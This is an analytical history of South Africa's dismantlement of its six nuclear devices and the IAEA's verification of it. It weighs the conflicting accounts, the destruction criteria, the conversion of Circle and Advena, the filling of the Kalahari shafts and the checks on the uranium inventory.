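# South Africa's nuclear dismantlement and whether a weapons capability can be erased

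## The South African programme and the ideas needed to judge its end

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. Between 1979 and 1989 it completed six nuclear devices and made the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh. The government took them apart in secret from 1990, joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons, and admitted in March 1993 that the weapons had existed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, then spent several months examining what remained.

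A government can melt down the core of a bomb and cut up the rest, but it has no comparable way to remove what the builders learned. Roughly 1,000 people worked on the South African programme at some point, and they kept their knowledge after the dismantling. In his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), President F. W. de Klerk told Parliament that an independent auditor had overseen the destruction of all the hardware and design information. Later in the speech he called the country's enrichment technology, which had produced the uranium for its bombs, "an important asset for South Africa". Whether South Africa gave up a weapons capability or only its weapons therefore depends on which part of the capability one examines and how long the country would need to recover it.

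### From mining explosives to six devices

The programme began inside the civilian nuclear industry. South Africa mined a lot of uranium, and in the 1960s scientists at its Atomic Energy Board (AEB) looked for a way to enrich it at home so that it would sell for more. The AEB later merged with the state enrichment company to form the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), and many accounts use the later name for the whole period. In 1969 an AEC committee began to study whether nuclear explosions could be useful in mining, an idea the United States was then pursuing under its Plowshare programme. The minister responsible for mining approved secret research on such explosives in March 1971.

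Sources disagree about when this became a weapons programme. The year with the best official backing is 1974. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that Prime Minister John Vorster approved a limited deterrent that year, and de Klerk gave the same date. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC, wrote that Vorster's 1974 approval covered only peaceful explosives and a site to test them, and that the official aim changed in about 1977. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington 1999) lists these accounts and two other dates: 1973, from a US intelligence report, and October 1978, from officials of the state arms company Armscor. The early laboratory work does little to settle the matter, since explosives for mining and for a deterrent need the same uranium and much the same first experiments.

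Uranium came from the Y-plant, a pilot enrichment plant next to the AEC's research centre at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. Construction started in 1971, and the whole plant was running by March 1977. That July, Soviet satellites spotted two test shafts that South Africa had sunk in the Kalahari Desert. In August the Soviet government told the United States, which threatened serious consequences, and Vorster's government abandoned the site. The programme continued despite the pressure. South African leaders expected sanctions over apartheid whatever they did about the bomb, so giving it up seemed to bring them no benefit. Andre Buys, who later chaired an Armscor working group on nuclear strategy, recalled the mood: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." His remark gave the book chapter *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of attempts to coerce South Africa, its title.

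In April 1978 the government adopted a strategy with three steps. It would first neither confirm nor deny that it had a nuclear capability. If an invasion threatened, it would privately tell the United States or another power, hoping it would intervene. If that failed, it would reveal the capability publicly or set off a device underground. According to Stumpf, South Africa never went past the first step. The AEC finished the first device with a uranium core in November 1979. It was a demonstration device for an underground test, and nobody converted it into a weapon an aircraft could carry.

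That same year the government handed the weapons work to Armscor and left the AEC to supply the uranium and some of the theory. Armscor built a site called Circle about 15 kilometres from Pelindaba, opened it in 1981, and completed its first device in 1982. The plan was for seven devices, and in September 1985 President P. W. Botha confirmed that number as a ceiling. He also stopped work on plutonium weapons but allowed research on more advanced designs to continue, and Armscor built a second site, Advena, for that research. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* shows that Botha had already approved the figure of seven in July 1979, and the programme's annual budget rose from about 10 million rand in the early 1980s to between 20 and 25 million by the end of the decade. These facts fit poorly with Stumpf's view that the ceiling was "possibly the first sign" of the later reversal.

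De Klerk reversed the policy after becoming president in September 1989. In November he accepted a plan to stop production and dismantle the weapons. The Y-plant shut down in February 1990, and on 26 February he gave the written order to carry out the plan, which Stumpf treats as the official end of the programme. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA on 16 September, ten days after the last bomb uranium had gone back to the AEC.

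In November 1989 de Klerk accepted a plan to admit that South Africa had made weapon-grade uranium, which inspectors would detect anyway, but to deny that it had made weapons from it. Officials feared that if they confessed, inspectors would destroy buildings and equipment, as they had in Iraq after the Gulf War. When de Klerk disclosed the weapons to Parliament on 24 March 1993, he complained that allegations that South Africa was hiding uranium were becoming a campaign and harming its nuclear exports. *South Africa* (1993), a CIA brief written the next day, likewise described the disclosure as an attempt to end foreign and domestic scrutiny.

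The programme was small. *South Africa's Nuclear Deterrent Programme and Non-Proliferation Policy* (1993), a PPNN paper from a workshop held in Zimbabwe a week after the speech, puts the workforce at about 400 at any one time and about 1,000 over the whole period. It puts the cost at 700 to 800 million rand, less than 0.5% of the defence budget. Stumpf puts the cost at under 680 million rand, or about 200 million US dollars at the 1995 exchange rate, and output at less than one device a year. The IAEA chronology lists one device in 1979, one in 1982 and the other four between 1987 and 1989, so even the busiest years produced only one or two.

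### Why the government gave the weapons up

Writers explain the decision by security, the coming change of government, isolation and cost, and most combine several of these. De Klerk stressed security, arguing that a deterrent had lost its purpose because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was to become independent and the Cold War was ending. He repeated this years later in an article for Gulf News, *South Africa*, where he also wondered whether the weapons had ever made sense. Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, agrees about security but argues that the government must also have worried, without ever admitting it, that weapons or uranium would pass to a radical successor, black or white. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* puts the end of apartheid first, arguing that white leaders preferred to dismantle the arsenal rather than leave it to Nelson Mandela's African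 National Congress (ANC). Officials did have the question in mind, since a memorandum by the diplomat Richard Carter, *Main Points Arising from Luncheon on 14 November 1989*, records a discussion of what an ANC government would imply. Stumpf adds isolation to security, because treaty membership together with political reform offered a way back into international trade and diplomacy. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, considers security, international pressure and the politics of the organisations involved, while Long and Grillot (2000) argue that leaders' ideas and beliefs explain the decision better than security theory does. Cost is the weakest explanation. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, describes armed forces that resented the expense, but half a percent of a defence budget is rarely enough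 to decide such a matter. Security explains why the leaders no longer needed the weapons, but explaining why they destroyed them instead of storing them requires either the fear of a successor or the wish to join the treaty.

The two motives conflict over what a state should destroy. A government that fears its successor has reason to destroy its weapon drawings, but it also has reason to keep its records if it wants foreign trust. South Africa did some of both.

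### Uranium and safeguards

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises this share and leaves behind a much larger quantity of depleted uranium, called tails, which has lost much of its uranium-235. The same plant can produce different levels of enrichment if it is run for longer or arranged differently. South Africa's Y-plant at different times produced uranium with 3.25% uranium-235 for test fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station, 45% for the SAFARI-1 research reactor, which has produced medical isotopes, and about 80% for the first nuclear device.

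Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235. The 45% fuel for SAFARI-1 was therefore HEU, although its purpose was civilian, and the 3.25% fuel for Koeberg was not. Weapons generally use uranium enriched well above 20%. For planning, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of material from which it cannot rule out a bomb. For HEU, this is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. South Africa declared a few hundred kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in 1991, many times that amount.

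Safeguards are the IAEA's system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The state declares what material it has and where, and records every movement. Inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh, sample and seal. In South Africa, for instance, the IAEA sealed the vaults that held the declared uranium, and inspectors returned at least once a month.

Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is accurate, and complete, meaning that it lists everything it should. Suppose a state declares one container holding five kilograms of HEU. An inspector who opens the container and finds five kilograms has shown that the declaration is correct. Showing that it is complete is much harder, because the inspector would have to establish that no second container exists anywhere in the country. Official findings are therefore worded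 carefully. In 1992 the inspectors reported that they had "found no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete, rather than that it was complete. The IAEA did not reach its broader conclusion, the formal finding that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities, until 2010.

To be complete, a new NPT member's declaration must cover its nuclear material, and the facilities that hold it, as they stand when its safeguards agreement takes effect. It does not have to cover the country's past. By September 1991 South Africa had moved all the HEU out of Circle and decontaminated the site, so it could leave the weapons out of its first declaration. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* quotes Stumpf as recalling, "They never asked us, so we never had to lie." A declaration that omitted the six dismantled bombs could still be correct and complete in the IAEA's sense.

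### The parts of a weapons capability

The capability to make nuclear weapons consists of several very different things, and a state can lose some of them while keeping the rest. It includes the material, above all HEU, the devices themselves, the workshops and other sites where people build and test them, and the records of how to do so. It also depends on people whose skill is partly tacit, because they learned it by practice, in teams, and never wrote all of it down. Outside suppliers provide equipment, materials and training. Finally, an organisation has to coordinate all this, pay for it and decide what it is for.

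The inspection team that came to South Africa in 1993 worked from a written list of objectives, which appears in the IAEA report. Comparing those objectives with the parts of the weapons capability shows fairly well which parts the inspections could address.

| Part | In South Africa | Place in the inspectors' objectives, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | HEU from the Y-plant, with natural and depleted uranium | Confirm that all of it was back in peaceful use and under safeguards |
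| Devices | Six complete, one incomplete | Confirm the destruction of parts specific to weapons |
| Workshops and sites | Pelindaba, Circle, Advena, the Kalahari test shafts | Confirm closure or conversion; see the shafts made useless |
| Records | Drawings, manufacturing files, operating logs | Obtain information about the destruction of design documents |
| People | About 1,000 over the programme's life | None; staff gave interviews as witnesses |
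| Suppliers | Foreign and domestic firms | None |
| Organisation | The AEC, Armscor and the government committees above them | Discuss how to maintain assurance that the capability would not return |

The objectives at the top of the table concern things an inspector can measure or visit. Those further down are vaguer, and the last entries have no objective at all. Suppliers were deliberately left out. Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the team, reports that South Africa barred questions about foreign sources of materials, equipment and expertise because the answers could have exposed people and companies to prosecution for breaking sanctions. The team therefore could not properly test de Klerk's assurance to Parliament that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country. There are reasons to doubt that the programme was so self-contained.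 Pabian writes that South Africa secretly evaded some export controls, and he quotes the founder of its nuclear programme, A. J. Roux, who in 1976 said its progress was largely due to American training and assistance. According to Kelley's timeline, tritium, a form of hydrogen with both military and civilian uses, arrived from Israel in 1977. The IAEA was told that none of it was used in weapons work and that it ended up in luminous light sources.

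There was no established procedure for dealing with people who had weapons expertise. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, asked why governments had built an elaborate international system to safeguard nuclear material but almost nothing equivalent for weapons expertise. In 1993, South Africa passed a law that made it a crime for its citizens to help develop nuclear weapons. Such a law limits what people may do with their knowledge but does not remove it.

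A weapons capability also depends on organisation, which is easy to overlook. In Kelley's account, the South African programme had able people but poor links between the groups they worked in. The AEC's scientists understood the physics but took little interest in military needs. Armscor's engineers at Circle were good at reliability, manufacturing and security, but they had no training in physics and worked without the scientists who had produced the original design. The armed forces said so little about what they wanted that no military requirement specified the weapons' explosive power. Kelley blames these divisions for much of the programme's poor performance. If he is right, breaking up an organisation removes part of the capability even when all its members stay in the country, and a state that wanted the capability back would have to do more than find its old staff.

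### Disarmament, production and irreversibility

Disarmament, in the narrow sense, means that a state has no weapons. South Africa had reached that point by the middle of 1991. Removing the capability to make new weapons goes further, and South Africa did this only in part. It closed the Y-plant and cleared the workshops, but it kept its HEU, under safeguards, and continued to run a larger enrichment plant, designed for reactor fuel, until March 1995.

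Irreversibility refers to how hard it would be to restore what has been destroyed. The IAEA team needed practical criteria for this. It counted a component as destroyed if nobody could any longer measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if its function was no longer recognisable, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building it again. It agreed a similar criterion with the South African authorities for the Kalahari test shafts, which counted as useless once reopening them would be harder or more expensive than constructing new ones.

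Both standards are sensible for objects, but they are based on how hard it would be to start afresh, which depends on who is building. A team that has already made six devices can make a seventh more easily than a team that has made none, even if every part of the first six is scrap. So each component in a programme can pass the IAEA's test while the capability as a whole remains fairly easy to rebuild.

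A more useful measure of the capability as a whole is rebuilding time, meaning how long the state would need to regain the capability if it decided to. This measure can also be used to compare rollback, in which a state gives up something it already has, with the more common case of a state that stops before acquiring it. Both states may own no weapons and have signed the same treaty, but the one that rolled back has much less left to learn. Stumpf observed that the NPT and its inspection arrangements "were not designed to deal with" rollback.

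If a state can rebuild the different parts of a weapons programme in parallel, the time it needs depends mainly on the part that takes longest to replace. Destroying a part that it could replace in a month adds little to that time if another missing part would take five years. According to Stumpf, South Africa originally built its devices at the rate the Y-plant could supply uranium for them. It still had that uranium when it joined the NPT.

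## Taking apart the devices, the test shafts and the workshops

South Africa removed the uranium from the devices first, and handled it far more carefully than anything else in the programme. Planning started before de Klerk's written order. On 31 January 1990 General Geldenhuys, the head of the armed forces, set out in the South Africa Defence Force's *Programme for Dismantling of Weapons* (1990) how the weapons were to leave their vaults. This needed settling because a complete device could leave the vault only after three ministers and the head of government had each entered part of a code, according to ISIS, a Washington research group whose 1994 account draws on interviews with Armscor officials. De Klerk signed the authorisation, the Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990), on 26 February.

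De Klerk appointed a steering committee of senior officials from the AEC, Armscor and the Defence Force, chaired by Stumpf, to run the work. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, reproduces the committee's seven instructions. The committee was to take the six devices apart safely, melt down the uranium from them and from the unfinished seventh device, and return the metal to the AEC. It was to decontaminate Armscor's facilities, convert them to conventional weapons and commercial work, and destroy all the hardware and technical information. It also had to close the Y-plant and advise the government on when to join the NPT. The instructions included nothing about the test shafts in the Kalahari.

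### Getting the uranium out

The committee spent the first half of 1990 on safety and security procedures. De Klerk approved the dismantling programme in July, and work on the first device began that month. Staff at Circle took the HEU out of each device, melted it and cast it into ingots. They kept the ingots in a vault, on shelves designed to prevent a chain reaction between them. Between 14 March and 6 September 1991, Armscor sent all the HEU back to the AEC at Pelindaba.

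Melting the weapon parts destroyed their secret shapes and left plain metal that the AEC could weigh and enter in its books. It did not change the uranium's enrichment, so someone could still cast and machine the ingots into parts for a bomb.

The shipments travelled at night. At first Armscor had military guards patrol the road, but they drew the attention of nearby residents, one of whom demanded to know what was going on. Armscor withdrew the guards, and ISIS reports that later shipments drew less curiosity.

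Stumpf wrote that the dismantling was "essentially complete" by the end of June 1991. If so, undoing a decade of work by the AEC and Armscor took about a year. De Klerk later told Parliament that South Africa had dismantled the weapons before it joined the NPT on 10 July, a claim the Nuclear Weapon Archive calls incorrect. It may be true of the devices, if dismantling only means removing the uranium, but the last of that uranium left Circle, a weapons site, eight weeks after South Africa joined. The date that mattered to the inspectors was 16 September, when the safeguards agreement took effect, and by then Circle held no HEU.

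It was also very clean. Workers had removed walls in the uranium section, broken out the concrete floor and reduced radioactivity to background level. The furnace and casting equipment had gone to the AEC. An Armscor official told ISIS that they wanted the room clean enough for the government to plausibly deny that the programme had ever existed, and several of those involved did not think it would ever become public. This demolition, the most thorough in the whole process, also removed physical evidence that could have helped inspectors later. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, draws six lessons from comparing South Africa with Iraq and Libya. The first is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible.

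Even so, the cleaning did not remove every trace. In 1993 the IAEA team learned of a small explosives test site near Potchefstroom, one of the few programme facilities it had not known about. The team picked up a piece of shrapnel at the site and had it analysed. To everyone's surprise, it carried a little HEU, although nobody had reported using any there. The South Africans explained that Armscor had machined the test's metal parts on the same lathes at Circle that it used for HEU, and Kelley considered this an adequate answer.

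### The empty devices

By September 1991 none of the devices contained uranium, but most of their other parts still existed. What happened to those parts over the next eighteen months is less clear.

Stumpf's account suggests that the whole job was finished in 1991, but ISIS reports that the main non-nuclear components remained after the uranium was removed, that destruction of many of them began in 1992, and that less important ones lasted into 1994. According to Kelley, South Africa kept the weapons intact at Circle, without their uranium, "as a hedge to allow a return to an active programme", and decided to dismantle them only in 1993.

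ISIS and Kelley differ by about a year over when the destruction started, but they agree that much of the hardware still existed after South Africa joined the NPT. The IAEA report does not contradict this. It gives only an end date, 23 March 1993, by which South Africa had destroyed the sensitive components or damaged them beyond re-use.

Kelley's explanation is harder to confirm than his dates. He first came to Circle in the spring of 1993, when the destruction was nearly finished, so he could not have seen what was there in 1991 or 1992, and he cites no document as evidence of a hedge. The steering committee had instructions to destroy all the hardware, but an organisation that was losing its staff and its purpose might simply have been slow about it. However, when Armscor had a deadline, it stripped Circle's uranium rooms to the ground within weeks. Cutting up six sets of parts was no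 bigger a job, so the delay was probably at least convenient to someone.

Such a hedge would have helped little while inspectors were watching the uranium. The uranium was back at Pelindaba, under monthly IAEA inspection from late 1991, and Armscor no longer had a place to cast or machine it. To rebuild its bombs, the government would have had to take the ingots out of safeguarded storage, set up a uranium workshop again and make new cores. The inspectors would most likely have noticed the missing ingots before the first core was ready. The stored hardware would still have been useful, since it would have saved the work on everything except the cores.

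Nobody outside South Africa monitored the hardware. The safeguards agreement did not cover the devices once their uranium had been removed, and inspectors had no access to Circle, so they could not have found them.

### How the parts ended up

Under a written procedure, Armscor sorted the mechanical, electrical and pyrotechnic components by how much each would reveal about the design. Staff had orders to reduce the sensitive ones to raw material or harmless pieces, cut and melt them, or, if they were pyrotechnic, detonate them.

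The IAEA team found brief handwritten lists of the parts removed from each deliverable device. It found no records of the dismantling of the 1979 demonstration device or the earlier experimental models, or of the destruction of their parts. Armscor had kept a log book of how it built each completed weapon, and the inspectors compared these logs with the dismantling lists. They then checked the identification numbers on the surviving parts, which matched the records. This is decent evidence that the lists were correct, but weaker evidence that they were complete, because the comparison would not have revealed a part that was neither listed nor kept.

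Kelley calls the destruction of the non-nuclear parts "haphazard". Staff cut some steel parts into unusable pieces but kept the pieces in storage, and they stored other parts whole. Months after the programme had officially ended, visitors could still see measuring gauges in the laboratory and odd pieces in the workshops. Even so, Kelley judges that the weapons themselves were certainly beyond re-use. His account differs from the official one over how orderly the process was, but the two are close on the result. The IAEA reported no indication of any sensitive component that South Africa had not either made useless or converted to peaceful work.

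The weapons inspection was also small. Kelley estimates that it took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium. The IAEA's statute does not let it spread weapon designs, and Kelley was the only person on its staff with clearance to look at them. A Russian contractor helped him in June 1993. Colleagues from countries without nuclear weapons could inspect only sites and equipment that revealed nothing about the design.

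At least one piece of the devices is still on show, in a small sculpture of a plough that Foreign Minister Pik Botha gave the IAEA in 1994. The sculpture is made of non-nuclear metal from one of the dismantled bombs. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation borrowed it for a panel discussion, which the center describes in *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2015).

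### What the auditor saw

Wynand Mouton, a retired professor of physics, was the auditor who, according to de Klerk, had overseen all the destruction. Stumpf similarly wrote that the president had appointed Mouton to audit "the entire process".

Kelley describes a much narrower job for Mouton, who had no part in designing the dismantling. He largely confined himself to watching the uranium come out of the weapons and go back to the AEC, and Kelley thinks this was done well. He did not oversee the destruction of the non-nuclear components or the disposal of the technical documents on physics and engineering. On 23 March 1993, the day before de Klerk's speech, Mouton declared the programme destroyed.

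These accounts may differ because the auditor's appointment was broader than the work he did. The surviving records suggest this. The uranium records were detailed enough for the IAEA to match Armscor's figures with the AEC's, while the hardware records were handwritten lists with whole devices missing. An auditor who had followed the hardware closely would presumably have asked for better records.

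If Kelley is right, Mouton's declaration covered much that he had not watched. This matters little for the uranium, because the IAEA later audited the transfers itself. But the evidence for the hardware is then limited to the word of the officials who ran the programme, the matching serial numbers and what a handful of inspectors could see afterwards.

### When a thing counts as destroyed

The inspectors found a store of damaged parts and had to judge whether the parts were damaged enough to count as destroyed. The most decisive of the IAEA's three criteria was that nobody could restore a part "faster or more economically than it could be redesigned or rebuilt". The test shafts passed once the measures taken had directly made restoring them "more difficult or expensive than the construction of new facilities".

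Both formulas compare the time and money needed to restore the old part (R) with the time and money needed to make a new one (N). A state that wants the part back will choose the easier route, so it spends the smaller of R and N. Cutting, melting and filling with concrete all raise R. The test marks the point where R reaches N. Beyond that point, the state is better off making a new part, so further damage to the old one doesn't slow rebuilding.

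None of this changes N, which depends on the builders and on their drawings, machines and suppliers. A state whose old parts have all passed the test has lost its head start, but it can still start over, which would take N.

An Armscor official told the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) that by the time the programme stopped, Armscor could have made the devices routinely. The buildings had also gone up quickly. Armscor built Circle during 1980 and opened it in May 1981, and built the test site near Potchefstroom in three months.

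The test is also easier for skilled builders to pass. People who have made the same part several times can make a new one cheaply, so even moderate damage can make an old one not worth repairing. The same damaged part could be worth a great deal to a country that has never made one, because it shows sizes, materials and how things fit together. Comparing costs suits the question of whether South Africa could rearm, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the scrap were sold abroad.

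The other two criteria, about dimensions and function, deal with that danger. But the IAEA's wording joins the three with "or", so read literally, meeting any one of them is enough. A steel part cut into pieces could then count as destroyed because nobody would bother to weld it back together, even though anyone could still measure it. Kelley remarks that the cut-up parts in storage could have been useful models for a new programme. The inspectors do not seem to have read their definition so loosely. They recommended the complete destruction of any remaining component, photograph or drawing that could reveal significant dimensions or make the engineering easier, and they pointed out examples.

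The standard for the shafts is looser in one respect and stricter in another. A part meets its standard only if restoring it would save neither time nor money compared with replacing it. A shaft meets its standard if restoring it would be either harder or more expensive than digging a new one, but equal difficulty and expense would not be enough, as they would be for a part. These differences are small and may not have been deliberate, and the comparison is rarely close for a deep shaft in the desert.

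### The Kalahari shafts

The two shafts at Vastrap, north of Upington, were 385 and 216 metres deep. They had been closed once before, and that closure shows why the IAEA wanted a standard.

The AEC sealed the test shafts when it abandoned the site in August 1977. About ten years later the government asked Armscor how long it would need to carry out an underground test, and Armscor wanted to inspect one of the shafts before answering. It put up a corrugated iron shed over the opening to hide the work, while the military held target practice nearby as cover. The shaft had water in it, and pumping the water onto the sand might have alerted foreign intelligence agencies, so the crew drove it away in containers. They then lowered a probe, which, according to ISIS, showed that the shaft was still intact. Stumpf dates the visit to 1987 and explains that an underground test was still part of the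 third phase of the deterrent strategy.

The decade of closure had therefore set South Africa back very little. The 1977 sealing clearly failed to meet the IAEA's later standard, because pumping out a shaft is much easier than sinking one.

The steering committee took no further recorded action on the shafts, which were still there when South Africa joined the NPT. Inspectors took an interest in the site before de Klerk's speech. In *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, IAEA staff members von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos recall using information from member states to choose sites for environmental sampling, including one in the Kalahari. South African officials readily let them in but claimed not to know exactly what had happened there.

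After the speech there was no more reason to be vague. Armscor wrote a plan for filling the shafts, included suggestions from the IAEA team and started work in June 1993. It ran into practical difficulties, which the IAEA report does not describe, and finished the job between 26 and 30 July while inspectors watched. ISIS's video page *Rendering Useless of South African Test Shafts by ARMSCOR* describes drilling through the cement covers and filling the holes with sand, scrap metal and cement. According to the IAEA, Armscor also cast plugs of reinforced concrete at various depths. Members of the team visited the shafts on 11 August and concluded that they were useless.

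This was the best-verified physical destruction in the programme. The two sides agreed on the standard first, and inspectors watched the work and later came back to check it. The devices, by contrast, had already been destroyed when inspectors tried to work out what had been there.

Closing the test shafts still only removed a head start. Work on the original shafts had begun in 1975, and the first was ready by November 1976. Most of the equipment used there was standard, and the team suggested scrapping only the cages for lowering people and cameras. By 1993 the air force was using Vastrap as a firing range, so the land remained in military hands, and the AEC did not need to repeat the search for a suitable site that it had started in 1973. But sinking a new shaft in open desert is slow, and satellites had detected South Africa doing it before.

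### Circle, Advena and their machines

The IAEA team asked for much less destruction at the workshops. It wanted South Africa to destroy the weapons-specific equipment and put the rest to peaceful use. Most of the equipment was ordinary industrial machinery, so most of it survived.

Circle had 8,000 square metres of floor space, hidden inside a test track for military and other vehicles. Advena, five minutes away, was barely finished when the programme ended. Building it and upgrading Circle had cost 36 million rand, or about 10 million US dollars at the 1994 exchange rate. Denel, the state arms manufacturer, took over both sites and ran them commercially, but ISIS found that by 1994 they had less business than their managers had hoped. Half of Advena's workforce had already lost their jobs in 1991. At Pelindaba, the AEC had abandoned some of its old weapons buildings and was using others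 for non-nuclear work. One of them, where it had tested uranium for the first device, held only old equipment and waste barrels during a visit described in the ISIS account.

Staff decontaminated the machine tools that had shaped the uranium and the explosives, and by September 1993 the tools were available for commercial work. South African officials told the IAEA that they had disabled the computerised equipment for testing the weapons by destroying its software. This was a weak measure, because the equipment would work again if anyone had kept a copy. According to Kelley, much of the remaining equipment went to other arms firms, including Denel Aviation and Pretoria Metal Pressings, an ammunition maker next door to Advena that had never been part of the programme. Some key staff also moved to Pretoria Metal Pressings.

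Advena was also looking for customers for its machining. Kelley remembers a sales brochure that advertised a five-axis milling machine with a drawing of a complicated part. The drawing came from the research on more advanced weapons, but the brochure presented it only as an example of what the machine could do. This is a fairly good example of what conversion meant, since the owners kept the same machine and sold its time to anyone who needed difficult shapes in metal.

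Inspectors had less power in South Africa than in Iraq, whose example had alarmed South African officials. Iraq had lost a war and had to accept whatever the UN Security Council imposed. South Africa had broken no agreement with the IAEA and had invited the inspectors itself. Kelley points out that they could only observe and report there. They could recommend melting down a part but could not order it.

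The country's long-range missiles received rougher treatment. US inspectors, working under a separate arrangement, physically destroyed much of what they found. At Somchem, an explosives and propellant factory near Cape Town, South Africa had cast large solid-fuel rocket motors in pits. When Kelley saw the pits, they had been partly filled with concrete so that only small rockets could be made there. Nobody did anything similar to a nuclear workshop. Concrete works well for a pit because the pit's depth limits what can be cast in it, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for a lathe.

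The AEC did its earliest work on the devices at Somchem in the 1970s and then left, and by 1993 the factory had no known link to the weapons programme. Yet Kelley found it far more interesting than Circle or Advena as a base for a future programme. It already had the materials, test facilities, computer codes and experienced people, some of which Advena would have needed years to develop. He took a similar but milder view of two other military sites, the ammunition plant at Naschem and the firing range at Alkantpan. The IAEA report, however, describes Alkantpan's measuring equipment as not particularly useful for nuclear weapons work. None of these sites could count as part of the former programme, and they stayed open as ordinary arms factories and ranges. Dismantling the sites that had made the bombs therefore left in place an industrial base that could support a new attempt, and some of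 that base was better equipped than the sites that closed.

### Watching the equipment until 2004

If a state keeps its machines, outsiders can only watch what it does with them. The South African government gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the old programme and to request access to other places case by case. Olli Heinonen, who later ran the IAEA's safeguards department, writes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that from 1993 the work also included arrangements for early detection of any attempt to rebuild the programme.

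In practice this meant keeping track of certain equipment with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and presses. This became harder to justify as the years passed. The machines moved to other firms and industries, and by Kelley's account they were clearly not serving a new weapons programme. The safeguards agreement did not require the IAEA to follow them, and doing so used resources the agency needed elsewhere. Kelley adds that the bombs had been so elementary that South Africa would be unlikely to make them again. This is an argument about South Africa's intentions, since the simple design would have made a second attempt easier.

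In 2004 the IAEA sent a special mission to settle the matter. The inspectors returned to Pelindaba, Circle and Advena, and also visited Pretoria Metal Pressings, Somchem and Naschem. The visits covered firms that had inherited equipment, as well as sites that could have supported a weapons programme but had never been part of this one. The inspectors re-examined equipment and interviewed staff. They found that the programme's parts had been spread among other industries, and they saw no nuclear activity at the sites capable of it.

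The mission probably had few earlier records to compare with what it saw. Kelley reports that by 2004, after several office moves and retirements, the IAEA could find almost none of its detailed notes and photographs from 1993. The mission could see what the machines were doing that year, but it would have struggled to account for every machine on the original list.

The special monitoring ended with that visit, and South Africa returned to ordinary safeguards. These had become somewhat stronger in 2002, when the country accepted an additional protocol to its agreement that gives inspectors wider rights to ask questions and visit suspicious places. But safeguards focus on nuclear material and normally don't cover a machine tool in an aircraft factory.

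## How inspectors checked that no uranium was missing

From the start, the IAEA's work in South Africa focused mostly on the uranium. On 20 September 1991, four days after the safeguards agreement took effect, the agency's member states asked its director general, Hans Blix, to "verify the completeness" of South Africa's declared installations and material. Their resolution, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1991), does not mention weapons, and de Klerk did not admit that South Africa had built any until eighteen months later.

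Member states were suspicious of South Africa even without an admission. In the early 1980s the UN General Assembly had demanded that South Africa stop developing "the capability to produce nuclear weapons", according to a paper the IAEA prepared for its members. The agency's own General Conference had repeatedly called on South Africa to open all its nuclear installations to inspection (IAEA 1985). The Y-plant nevertheless operated without inspectors until it closed. When South Africa declared several hundred kilograms of HEU, its African neighbours wanted to know whether that was all of it.

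Iraq had given the IAEA its own reason to check that a country's declaration was complete. Iraq had promised to declare all its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors had checked what it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned how much it had left out. One fertiliser plant, which the United States bombed on the third night of its air campaign, was a large undeclared producer of uranium concentrate. The United States had known this, Kelley writes, but the IAEA had not. Former inspectors discuss the effect on the agency in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history by PNNL, a US government laboratory. They remember a long argument in Blix's office about whether a correct declaration was also a complete one. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team in South Africa, describes the outcome: "Correctness is not good enough, completeness is where we need to go."

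Inspectors cannot hope to find a few undeclared containers of metal by searching a country the size of South Africa, but they can calculate how much HEU an enrichment plant should have produced. The plant moves uranium-235 from one stream of uranium to another without creating any, so all the uranium-235 in a bomb core must once have entered the plant in the feed. If inspectors can establish how much uranium-235 went in and how much came out in other forms, they can work out how much HEU there should be and compare that with what the state has declared.

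### Counting the declared stock

South Africa sent the IAEA its first inventory on 30 October 1991, listing the material it held at the end of September. Inspectors began checking the list in November. They had never seen several of the plants, and some used South African processes found nowhere else, so the two sides held a seminar where the IAEA explained its accounting rules and the operators explained how their plants worked. In 1992 inspectors counted the stock at all the facilities at nearly the same time, which makes it hard to move a container between buildings and have it counted twice.

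Von Baeckmann and colleagues describe corrections to the list for errors that inspectors found, estimates that the operators later replaced with measurements, and uranium recovered while cleaning old equipment. They thought such corrections were to be expected with a fuel cycle of that size. By September 1993 the IAEA had sent 22 missions and carried out more than 150 inspections of individual sites.

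A separate team of senior staff checked whether South Africa had declared all its uranium. The AEC first offered the operating records of the closed Y-plant, but the team said these were not enough. The team then obtained the Y-plant's accounts and electricity consumption; the records of the larger Z-plant, which made reactor fuel; a history of all imports; and the AEC's yearly figures for uranium it could not account for. The results appear in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992).

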